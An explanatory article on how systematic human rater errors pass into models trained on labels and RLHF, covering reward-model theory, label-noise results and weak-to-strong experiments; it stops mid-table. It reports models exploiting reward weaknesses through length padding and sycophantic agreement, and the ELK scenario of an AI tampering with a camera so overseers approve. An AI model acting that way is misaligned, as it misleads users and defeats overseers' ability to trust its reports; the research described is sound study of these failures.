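# Systematic errors of human raters and which of them AI models learn

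## What a rater's error is and how labels train a model

AI developers pay people, called raters (or annotators, labellers or crowd workers), to label data. A rater may record whether a scan shows a tumour, whether a post is hateful, or which of two chatbot answers is better. Many of the mistakes raters make follow a pattern. For instance, a hurried rater may be more likely to accept a false answer if it is well written. A model trained on the labels might average such mistakes out, but it might also learn them, because nothing in the data distinguishes a consistent mistake from a rule of the task.

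Chatbots depend on these judgments because a language model that has completed only its first stage of training continues text instead of answering questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, explains that the most likely continuation of a quiz question is often another quiz question. Some of that later training uses programs to check whether a sum is correct or whether code passes its tests. No such program exists for tact or clarity, so developers rely on what people prefer. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists human annotation among the data sources of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Labels collected for one project can also influence later ones. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, calls for no new human labels, but one of its stages uses an existing reward model, which scores answers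 in place of human judges. Any errors the reward model has learned can pass to the new model.

### One comparison, from the screen to the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) grew out of research from around 2011 on inferring a goal from people's comparisons between behaviours. Its premise is that nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so preferences have to serve as a proxy, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Comparing two answers is also much easier than composing an ideal one.

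*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses a real comparison as its running example. A person asks whether the chatbot knows who the South African president is. One model gives only a name, Jacob Zuma. Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking the latest sources. The person prefers the second reply, and rightly, since Zuma left office in 2018. But that reply is also longer, more cautious and more polite, and the record does not show which of these qualities led the person to choose it.

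*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an interface that Anthropic used, in which the rater chats with a model, sees two replies at each turn, picks the more helpful and honest one, and records how strongly they prefer it. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so a mild preference counted as much as a strong one. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. One mistake in a ranking can therefore make several pairs wrong. If a rater ranks the worst of nine answers first, all eight pairs containing that answer are wrong.

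The developers then fit a reward model to these preference comparisons. They take a language model, remove its final layer, and have it output a single number, the score r. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The chance that a rater picks A depends only on how far A's score is above B's. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A's score is 1 point higher, raters pick A about 73% of the time, and if it is 3 points higher, about 95%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score shows how an answer compares with others but not how good it is in absolute terms.

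Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The South African comparison raises Ramaphosa's score relative to Zuma's, in proportion to the probability that the model had assigned to the opposite choice. If the rater had clicked on Zuma by mistake, training would have raised Zuma's relative score instead, and the adjustment would have been largest if the model already favoured Ramaphosa by a wide margin. Over many similar comparisons, the gap between two answers' scores settles at the logarithm of the odds, so if three in four raters choose A, its score ends up about 1.1 points higher. Bai and colleagues found on held-out data that the score gaps of a reward model trained for helpfulness matched the frequency of raters' choices very well. The score therefore predicts which answer raters will choose, and it reflects truth only to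 the extent that raters favour true answers.

In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting far from the original model because, as Liu and colleagues note, the language model may otherwise exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts and no human labels at this stage. A rater's judgment about South African politics can therefore affect answers on subjects that no rater looked at. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and fit the language model directly to the raters' choices. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) describe the concern that the trained system may learn to exploit errors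 in human judgment.

### What an error is measured against

Researchers can call a label wrong only if they have something more trustworthy to compare it with. But as Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) observe in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, nobody would need raters if the truth were available for every item. In practice, researchers test a sample of labels, and they differ in what they compare it with.

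The firmest standard for judging a rater wrong is a checkable fact. Raters in the Anthropic project often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, which anyone could have discovered by clicking. It is arguable whether those raters also broke their instructions, because Bai and colleagues had told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Sometimes the relevant fact is what happens afterwards. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), people used plans to answer maths and trivia questions, and their preferences between plans did not accurately predict which ones helped.

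When the facts can't be established, an expert's judgment often stands in for them, usually as "gold labels" on a small part of the data. But researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues warned that unrepresentative gold labels systematically miss errors, and *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that even experts can judge citations lazily.

A third standard is the written instructions. Harvey and colleagues use it when they define an error as a rater's failure to follow the instructions. They distinguish error from ambiguity, where the instructions leave the answer open, and from impossibility, where the item contains too little information. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) split 60 raters into three groups and gave each group the same 200 Twitter posts. Raters asked whether they personally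 found a post hateful agreed 73.9% of the time on average, while raters with detailed guidelines agreed 93.7% of the time. A control group with only a short definition of hate speech agreed 72.5% of the time, so it was the detail in the guidelines that raised agreement. The label "not hateful" on a given post may be a sincere opinion in the first group and an error in the second. Preference labelling mostly resembles the first group's task. Bai and colleagues, for example, let raters interpret "helpful" as they saw fit, so it was hard for a rater to violate the instructions.

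The remaining standard is the rater's own considered judgment. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four raters whether one statement followed from another, for 500 pairs of statements, and had them give a reason for every label. At least a month later, the same raters judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if no rater still endorsed the reasons they had given for it. For example, one text said that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents. A rater concluded that it could cost as much as $5, but later rejected that conclusion. Raters no longer endorsed about 11% of their own reasons. The method has the advantage of needing no outside authority, but a rater with a settled misconception will endorse it both times, and raters who read their colleagues' explanations may change their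 minds for social as well as logical reasons.

These standards don't include agreement among raters, the most common measure of label quality, because raters can agree when they have all misread the task in the same way.

### When disagreement is information

Developers have usually handled disagreement between raters by majority vote, assuming, sometimes correctly, that the outvoted rater made a mistake. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" only when it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and "signal" when the task requires raters to draw on their own beliefs and experience. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works and finds a general shift from removing disagreement towards modelling it.

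*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on preference comparisons. It examines samples of comparisons from two datasets where raters disagreed, and sorts the disagreements by apparent cause. More than 75% involved factors such as verbosity, complexity or a prompt that left the task open, while mistakes in the answers played a part in 14% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. The paper concludes that most disagreement reflects individual taste, which goes a little further than the method allows. When raters disagree over length, one may want detail and the other brevity, or one may simply have mistaken length for quality, and an outside reader cannot always tell which. The paper has stronger evidence that reward models, even after training on every individual label, give one answer clearly higher scores on pairs that divide raters,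 much as they do on pairs where raters agree.

Forcing a choice can also hide the fact that both answers are good. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. Either 1957 or 1963 can be a sound answer, because the Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia, with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. In the study, 20 Malaysians judged three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people judging each prompt and free to accept as many answers as they liked. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers won majority support. However, participants accepted about 65% of all answers, and random acceptance at that rate would produce roughly 80%. The result shows that people often accept more than one answer when the form lets them, but it is weak evidence that distinct cultural outlooks lie behind their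 choices. The example of the two dates is a better argument for that.

Treating every answer as a considered view is also risky. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that people routinely answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. So some labels neither express a preference nor misreport one.

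### Three cases

If a rater marks "17 × 24 = 398" as correct, the label is wrong because the product is 408. It is wrong regardless of the rater's taste, even if the instructions don't cover the case and other raters agree. But even an error this clear is harder to identify when raters choose which of two answers they prefer. A rater may notice the wrong product and still prefer that answer for its clear explanation, and the recorded choice will be the same as that of a rater who never checked the arithmetic.

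It is harder to tell whether a preference for length is an error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, with one reply of 356 words and another of 53. A rater who chooses the long reply because they want the considerations laid out makes no mistake, but a rater who skims both and assumes that more text means more thought makes one if the extra words are padding. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats long answers both as something users legitimately differ on and as a source of error, because longer answers look more helpful. Raters who did not write the prompt can also follow their own taste and still be wrong about the user's. Ouyang and colleagues concede that their raters had to guess what the user intended.

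Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. The two may therefore prefer different replies to someone who has just lost a job, and each choice is correct under that rater's reading. Neither rater has erred unless the instructions say which reading to use. If the developer intended one meaning but did not state it, the fault lies in the instructions, though the labels will miss the developer's target as regularly as if the rater were at fault. Asking the same rater again will not reveal the problem, because a rater who interprets the word the same way each time will give the same answer.

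### Random, systematic and shared error

Once a standard is fixed, errors differ in how they fall across the items. Let η(x) be the error rate, the probability that a rater labels item x wrongly. An error is random when nothing in the item predicts it. A rater whose finger slips on one item in twenty has η(x) = 0.05 everywhere, for easy and hard items alike. (The Bradley-Terry formula allows for chance of a different kind, since it expects reversals mostly where two scores lie close together.)

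An error is systematic when it is more likely on some identifiable items or tends to go in one direction. For example, a rater errs systematically if they pass 5% of wrong sums written in plain notation but 40% of those written in confident prose. Even inconsistent raters can favor one kind of judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters who contradicted themselves more often also tended to judge content less harmful.

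An error is shared when several raters make it on the same items. Suppose each rater is wrong on 20% of items. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three raters is wrong on about 10% of items, and a vote of nine on about 2%. If all the raters are wrong on the same 20% of items, the vote is also wrong on 20%, however many raters the developer hires. Systematic errors need not be shared. For example, one rater may always favour bullet points and another always dislike them, and such habits can cancel out across a large pool. A shared error also need not have a general cause, since a misprint in one question can mislead every rater who reads it without affecting any other question.

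The pattern of a rater error consists of which items it affects, in which direction it shifts the labels, and how many raters make it. A separate question is whether a model can learn that pattern from the labels and repeat it on items no rater has seen. This depends on the model and its data as well as on the raters.

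## When a model can learn a rater's error

Classifiers and language models usually learn by minimising log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded label. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gave that label a probability of 90%, and about 2.3 if it gave 10%. The loss depends on the label the rater recorded, even if that label is wrong. A model can therefore lower its loss by predicting raters' mistakes, if something in the items indicates when raters make them.

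### The one-half threshold

Suppose an item x has two possible labels and the raters' error rate on it is η(x). If the model gives probability p to the correct label, its average loss on the item is

−(1 − η(x)) log p − η(x) log(1 − p).

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = 1 − η(x). So with enough labels and a flexible enough model, the model's probabilities approach the frequencies of the raters' labels. If raters mislabel an item 30% of the time, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 30%. Developers usually take the more probable label as the model's answer, which is right where η(x) is below one half and wrong where it is above.

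Suppose raters check sums and judge 80% of them correctly. If they are equally likely to err on any sum, η(x) is 0.2 for every sum, and a model trained on their labels gives the right answer every time. But the raters may accept every false sum written in confident prose and judge everything else correctly. If such sums make up a fifth of the data, η(x) is 1 for those sums and 0 for the rest. The model then learns to accept them too, so it is right 80% of the time, and more labels only make it more confident in its wrong answers.

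A developer who compared these two models on new labels from the same raters would choose the wrong one. The model that is always right would agree with only 80% of the new labels, because the raters keep slipping, while the model that has learned the error would agree with all of them. Other patterns of error with the same overall accuracy give different results again:

| Where raters err | Raters' accuracy | Model's accuracy | Model's agreement with new labels |
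|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time on every item | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| 40% of the time on an identifiable half | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| 60% of the time on an identifiable third | 80% | 67% | 87% |
| Always, on an identifiable fifth | 80% | 80% | 100% |

A mistake that raters make 60% of the time on a third of the items does the most damage, because the model learns to make it every time.

Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, proved the two-label result in a general setting. As long as the probability of a wrong label depends on the item alone and stays below one half, the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones. But a classifier's excess error, the amount by which its error rate exceeds that of the best classifier, can be up to 1/(1 − 2ρ) times as large on the true labels as on the noisy ones, where ρ is the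 highest probability of a wrong label on any item. The factor is about 1.7 when ρ is 0.2, and 10 when ρ is 0.45. More data usually shrinks the excess error on the noisy labels, so developers can often make up for random mistakes by collecting more.

The threshold of one half can fail when the item does not settle the true answer. Suppose that six in ten scans of a certain appearance show a tumour, and that raters miss 30% of tumours but never report one that isn't there. They will report a tumour on 42% of these scans, so the model will answer "no tumour", although the raters were wrong on only 18% of them. However, *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that many kinds of noise, including noise that depends on the true class, leave the order of the probabilities unchanged. The scans most likely to show a tumour therefore still get the highest scores,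 and a developer who knows about the missed tumours can lower the cut-off.

The model must also be flexible enough to match the label frequencies, or it can fail to average out even random errors. Cannings and colleagues simulated data in which nine items in ten belonged to one class, then flipped 30% of the training labels at random. Two common methods, nearest neighbours and support vector machines, remained fairly accurate, especially with more data. Linear discriminant analysis, a more rigid method that assumes a bell-shaped distribution for each class, had performed very well on clean labels. With the noisy labels, its error rate stayed above the best possible rate even with large amounts of data.

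When an item has more than two possible answers, the right one needs only to be more common than any single wrong one. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, on text from simulated experts describing a fictional world. Each expert held false beliefs about a random selection of facts. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model completed more than 80% of them correctly, because the experts' wrong answers were scattered over many alternatives. This worked only when the model gave its most probable answer. When it drew answers at random according to its probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. *Transcendence* (2024) includes a proof that one source can be enough if its only errors come from answering at random. But non-experts tend to share misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues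 point out, and a popular wrong answer can outnumber the right one.

### Why a reward model keeps smaller tilts

The one-half threshold gives much less protection in RLHF, because a reward model outputs a score and small differences in score matter. Suppose raters judge answers by their quality plus a bonus of 0.5 for every extra 100 words, in the units of the Bradley-Terry formula. An answer that is worse by 1 but 300 words longer then has a net advantage of −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. Raters prefer it with probability σ(0.5), about 62%, so most of the labels on such pairs are wrong.

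If the worse answer is only 100 words longer, its net advantage is −0.5 and raters prefer it 38% of the time. Most labels are now right, so a classifier could match most of them by always picking the better answer. But if raters judged on quality alone, they would prefer the worse answer only 27% of the time. To match the 38%, the reward model has to give the longer answer an extra half point, so it learns the length bias even from pairs where the bias seldom changes which answer raters prefer.

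Optimisation then amplifies the bias in the scores. In an idealised version of the last stage of RLHF, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is its score and β grows as developers weaken the penalty for drifting from the original model. In the pair where the worse answer is 300 words longer and scores 0.5 higher, if the original model was equally likely to write either answer, the trained model writes the worse one 62% of the time when β is 1, 88% when β is 4 and 99% when β is 10. The model can also raise its score by adding words to an answer without changing its quality, which is usually easier than improving it. The 0.5 is an invented figure, but researchers have measured length bias in real preference data.

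If raters randomly press the wrong button one time in ten, an answer with a 3-point advantage wins 86% of comparisons instead of 95%, and its fitted advantage shrinks to about 1.8 points. Optimisation still favours the better answer, but less strongly.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a general condition for this kind of amplification, defining sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief. For a given prompt, they pair each answer that agrees with the user with each answer that corrects the mistake, then average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model scores agreement higher on average exactly when the average log-odds are positive. In that case, light optimisation makes the language model more sycophantic.

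An average of log-odds can favour a different answer from a majority vote. Suppose raters favour the correction 55% of the time on nine pairs in ten, and favour the agreeing answer 95% of the time on the remaining pair. The majority is right on 90% of pairs, but the average log-odds are about 0.11 in favour of agreement, so the reward favours agreement too. Stronger optimisation can change the direction again, because a few answers with extreme scores begin to matter more than the average. The effect is also small if the original model almost never agrees with the false belief, since there is then little agreement for the reward to amplify.

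To see how often reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions on which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a language model produce several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more candidates, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction. This is good evidence that optimisation pushes answers in the direction the reward favours, but weaker evidence about why the reward favours it, because the experiment did not examine the raters' comparisons used to train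 these reward models.

### Four conditions for easy learning

A model learns a rater's error most easily when the error has a cause that appears in the model's input, consistently goes in the same direction, occurs often enough, and is simpler for that model than the correct rule.

Whether a model learns an error depends partly on whether its input reveals the cause. Suppose raters err 60% of the time when tired and 10% when rested, and half the labels come from each state. If the data do not record who was tired, an average of 35% of the labels for every item are wrong, and the model's most probable answer is right. If the data included the time of each label, the model would learn to give the wrong answer for the end of a shift, when raters are tired. A model can also learn the error from an input that is correlated with the hidden cause. If the longest items always come last in the day,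 for instance, it can learn to make tired raters' mistakes on long items.

Raters' habits can cancel out when they don't consistently push in the same direction. If half the raters favour bullet points and the other half dislike them equally strongly, the reward model learns no preference for or against them. A model that also receives an identifier for each rater could learn both habits, but someone would then have to specify whose habits it should follow when it answers.

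*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear regression on a stream of examples. The model first learns the directions in which its inputs vary most, and it learns almost nothing about those in which they vary least until it has seen far more data. A model trained on another model's outputs can filter out some of their noise in this way. By the same reasoning, an error linked to a rare feature, such as an unusual dialect, may have no effect on a model trained on a small dataset but a clear effect on one trained on a large dataset. A correct rule that depends on a rare feature will also take longer to learn.

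How simple a rule is depends on the model. If a model cannot multiply, "confident prose means a correct sum" may be the best rule it can find. A model that already multiplies well can easily use the correct rule, and if confident but false sums are rare in the data, it may never learn the raters' error. If they are common, arithmetic alone will not predict the labels, and the same model can reach a lower loss with the rule "pass the sum if it is right or if the prose is confident". A more capable model can therefore learn the correct rule more easily, but it can also learn more complicated errors.

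A large model can memorise mistakes one item at a time even when some of these conditions are not met. But this does not help it predict mistakes on new items, so such errors do not count as learnable here.

### What a student filters out

Some researchers have worked out how much of an error passes from a weak supervisor, meaning a less capable source of labels, to a strong student, the more capable model trained on them. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set out to explain a result from Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained GPT-4 on labels from the much weaker GPT-2 and found that it outperformed its supervisor. (Burns and colleagues also tested whether the pattern of the supervisor's errors matters.) The theorem concerns numerical predictions and measures error by the average squared difference:

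student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit,

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels after training. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 1.

The proof is geometric, with each possible set of predictions as a point and squared error as squared distance. Training moves the student to the point nearest the supervisor's labels among those it can reach. The theorem assumes that the student can also reach the truth, and that the reachable points form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two reachable points is also reachable. The angle at the student between the supervisor and the truth is then at least 90 degrees, because otherwise the student could get closer to the labels by moving towards the truth. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from supervisor to truth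 is at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the inequality above.

Both assumptions are reasonable if developers train only the last layer of a model whose earlier layers already represent the subject well. Charikar and colleagues compare this to a speaker of several languages who learns Italian more easily than someone who knows only English. The assumptions are doubtful for whole neural networks, and later work has relaxed them. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to cross-entropy, the form of log loss that classifiers use, but still needed a convex set or an approximation to one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removed the assumptions of convexity and that the student can represent the truth. In its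 ideal case, the student's predictions equal the average over all the supervisors that could have trained it, so the student loses the chance variation between supervisors but keeps any error they share.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account of which errors survive. They write the supervisor's labels as f + e, where f is the truth and e the error, and let P stand for replacing any function with the nearest one that the student can represent. A student trained on these labels ends up at P(f + e), and its average squared error, or risk, is

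A + ‖Pe‖².

Here A is the risk the student would have had with perfect labels, and ‖Pe‖² is the average square of the part of the error that the student can represent. The rest of the error has no effect on the student. For example, suppose a student predicts scores from an answer's length alone, and its supervisor overrates both long answers and answers from a favourite author. The student learns the length bias, but it learns the author bias only to the extent that the author's answers are longer or shorter than other people's.

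In a small example from the paper, two sets of labels have the same average squared error of 5, made up of a large error of 4 and a small error of 1. With perfect labels, the student's risk is 2. If the student can represent only the small error, its risk is 2 + 1 = 3, and it does better than its supervisor. If it can represent only the large error, its risk is 2 + 4 = 6, and it does worse. A developer who knew only the accuracy of the labels could not tell which result to expect.

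The formula also shows why a more powerful student is not always better. As a student becomes able to represent more functions, A falls, but ‖Pe‖² can rise. A student that could represent every function would have A = 0 but would learn the whole error, for a risk of 5. That is better than 6 but worse than a more limited student's 3. In practice, capable models usually also represent a subject differently from weaker ones, so these figures do not predict what a larger language model will do.

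Li and Cai acknowledge that their results hold only for squared loss and linear learners, with the same learner for every supervisor. The exact formula above also requires the student to fully fit whatever it can represent. Training all the layers of a neural network makes the learner nonlinear, and RLHF uses a different loss. All the experiments are synthetic. In one, the correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did, but the researchers built those errors themselves and leave open how often real errors have such structure. Li and Cai also prove that disagreement between supervisors cannot reveal an error that all the supervisors share.

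### Predicting an error and acting on it

A model that can predict a rater's error need not repeat it. It may be able to work out both that a sum is wrong and that raters will accept it, and its training affects which of these determines its answer. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this problem through a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system uses a model to predict what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and carries out sequences whose predicted footage people approve of. Some of these sequences might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and a person watching the footage could not tell. So the developers train another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter can use the prediction model's internal information,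 and they train it on cases simple enough for people to label.

Two different reporters could do well on those cases. The "direct translator" translates the prediction model's information about the vault into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer. The two agree whenever people can see what happened. If a theft does not show on camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

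Training favours the human simulator when the labels contain predictable mistakes. Suppose people predictably mislabel 1% of the training cases. A human simulator that predicts every label exactly has a loss of zero. A direct translator that always gives the truth a probability of 99% has an average loss of about 0.056, and it cannot remove this loss without taking the raters' mistakes into account. Christiano and colleagues expect that a training method that reliably found the direct translator with perfect labels would still find it if there were few enough mistakes. A method that needed only 10,000 labels, for instance, could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. They also suggest penalising an answer only when a person judges it clearly worse than an alternative. Uncertain or arbitrary judgments would then no longer give the human simulator an advantage, but confident mistakes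 still would.

Even perfect labels would not guarantee that training produces the direct translator. The human simulator would have the same loss, so the result would depend on which of the two training finds more easily. A follow-up, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, discusses cases in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, so a general preference for simple or fast models would favour the simulator.

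In their thought experiment, Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case, and count a training method as inadequate if they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails, however unlikely. The experiment therefore does not estimate how often real models become human simulators. Models can also learn many rater errors without simulating a person. For example, a reward model can add points for length without representing how people read. But the distinction matters in practice for reward models, because developers train them to predict raters' choices. A reward model that scored answers by their true quality would have a higher loss than one that also included the raters' length bias. A language model trained to maximise the biased score will then write longer answers, even if it could have recognised the extra words as padding.

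## Experiments that change the pattern of errors but not their number

In theory, two sets of labels with the same number of mistakes can produce very different models. A direct test keeps the number of wrong labels fixed and changes which ones are wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ran such a test at OpenAI and reported it in an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

In the main experiments, a small language model trained on correct labels stood in for a human rater as the weak supervisor. The researchers scored each student by its performance gap recovered (PGR). The PGR is 0.5 if, for example, the supervisor is right 60% of the time, a student trained on the supervisor's labels 70%, and a student trained on correct labels 80%. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. But students agreed with their supervisors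 more often than the supervisors were right, so they had also copied some mistakes.

### Errors a student can and cannot simulate

To control what the student could copy, Burns and colleagues used simpler models: linear classifiers trained on the numerical features that a frozen language model computes for each question in SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisor received some of these features and the student received all of them, so the student could reproduce any rule the supervisor had learned by ignoring the extra features. The supervisors learned from 10,000 questions and labelled another 13,000.

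Students trained on these labels were little more accurate than their supervisors, and they agreed with their supervisors far more often than the supervisors were right. The researchers also took the correct labels and flipped enough of them at random to match each supervisor's accuracy. Students trained on the random flips became much more accurate than their labels. In a third version, the researchers added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student's accuracy was close to that of the supervisor's original labels, so the student had removed the added noise but not the supervisor's mistakes.

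Burns and colleagues next trained full language models on six sets of labels for each task, all with the same error rate. One set came from a weak model. For the other five, the researchers started from the correct labels and flipped as many as the weak model had got wrong:

- labels chosen at random;
- the labels of the longest prompts;
- the labels of the shortest prompts;
- the labels about which a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident;
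- the labels that this strong model got right with the most confidence.

PGR differed greatly between the six sets, and so did the speed at which the students overfitted. With the weak model's labels, a student often became more accurate at first and only later began to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. With the longest-prompt flips, which are easy to fit, it began to reproduce the mistakes much sooner. With random flips, the student often kept improving throughout training, because it learned what the correct labels had in common and never modelled the errors.

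The longest-prompt flips don't closely resemble a human preference for length. A rater who is impressed by long answers accepts too many of them, whereas these flips changed labels both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. To predict them, a student has to work out the correct answer and then reverse it if the prompt is long. Students learned even this rule quickly, so they would probably learn a bias in a single direction at least as easily.

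The last experiment in the appendix made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak model's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", and asked what the student thought. The average PGR fell to 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a PGR of 0.2 puts the student at 64%, while 0.002 leaves it almost no better than its supervisor. The researchers also tried a "confidence loss", an extra training term that rewards confident predictions even when they contradict the supervisor. This had produced a PGR of about 0.8 on the original tasks but averaged only 0.046 here, although it still helped on several tasks. Real items don't include the rater's verdict, but a user's opinion stated in the prompt is a similar cue if raters tend to side with the user.

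### Why human errors might be easier to copy

One of the main results is that larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to fit those mistakes and the researchers did not stop training early. This seems reassuring, because if human errors behaved the same way, more capable models would copy fewer of them.

Burns and colleagues doubted that the result would carry over to human supervision. Before anyone trains a language model on labels, it learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it already has features that help it predict what people will think and say. Learning from that writing doesn't teach it to predict a smaller language model's mistakes. Human mistakes may therefore be much easier for it to imitate, and a model trained on human labels could more easily become the human simulator that Christiano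 and colleagues describe. The researchers concluded that their experiments might make weak supervision look better than it will be with people. They also suspected that the models had seen many of the test tasks in their training text, which would make the right answers unusually easy to draw out. As one check, they proposed having third-graders supervise a strong model.

Most of the follow-up work has kept models as supervisors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student that is 60% accurate can learn from a supervisor that is 70% accurate and end up at 75%, possibly because each has knowledge the other lacks. Li and Cai cite its experiments, on 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, as evidence that the student's gain depends on both the supervisor's accuracy and how well the two models complement each other. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong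 Generalization?* (2025) reports that strong models overfitted to their supervisors' wrong labels on two mathematics benchmarks. Discarding the wrong labels can create another problem, because the remaining questions may prepare the student poorly for hard ones.

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), Liu, Dong and Lei studied supervisors that learn from data with a misleading cue. Cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model can classify most photographs by their background, but it is likely to misclassify a camel on grass. The share of such unusual photographs in the supervisor's training data may differ from their share in the photographs it labels for the student. According to the theory, a student with enough labels always outperforms its supervisor if the two shares are equal. If they differ, the student may not outperform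 it even with unlimited labels, and the student's advantage tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows. This could happen in medicine if a supervisor was trained mostly on scans from one make of machine and then labelled scans mostly from another.

Experiments with ten pairs of models on several image benchmarks supported the theory. Retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident also improved its accuracy, without anyone having to identify the unusual photographs. But the guarantee for equal shares does not cover every kind of rater error. The theory assumes that both models can represent the truth and that the supervisor errs only because it learned from a limited number of noisy examples. A rater with a settled misconception would keep making the same mistake however many examples they saw.

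*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares training on real human labels with a method that needs none. The method searches for labels that are logically consistent and that a pretrained model can easily predict from one another. One test was to guess an author's gender from a writing sample, which language models do far better than people. A model trained on the method's labels did significantly better than one trained on human labels, so the model trained on human labels had not fully overcome its raters' mistakes. When the researchers used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, the assistant performed about as well as a version trained with human supervision. These comparisons show that human labels can limit a capable model. They do not separate the effect of the number of human errors from the effect of their pattern, which would require a second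 set of labels with as many mistakes in a different pattern.

### Human and synthetic errors on the same images

Wei, Zhu and colleagues had already made such a comparison in image recognition, in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021). They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs, 32 pixels square, that show four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel its 50,000 training images, with three workers for each image, and called the result CIFAR-10N. Individual labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote was wrong 9% of the time. The published rates imply that all three workers gave the same wrong label to about 240 images.

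The researchers then made synthetic labels with the same confusion matrix as the human labels. If people labeled 10% of deer as horses, for example, the researchers did the same to 10% of deer chosen at random. People, however, are more likely to mislabel some deer than others. To confirm this, Wei and colleagues sorted the images of each class into five groups of similar pictures and compared the errors across groups. The human errors varied between groups far more than chance could explain.

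A standard image network, ResNet-34, reached 92.9% accuracy after training on the correct labels. Its accuracy on correctly labelled test images fell much further with human errors than with synthetic ones:

| Training labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy with human errors | Accuracy with synthetic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
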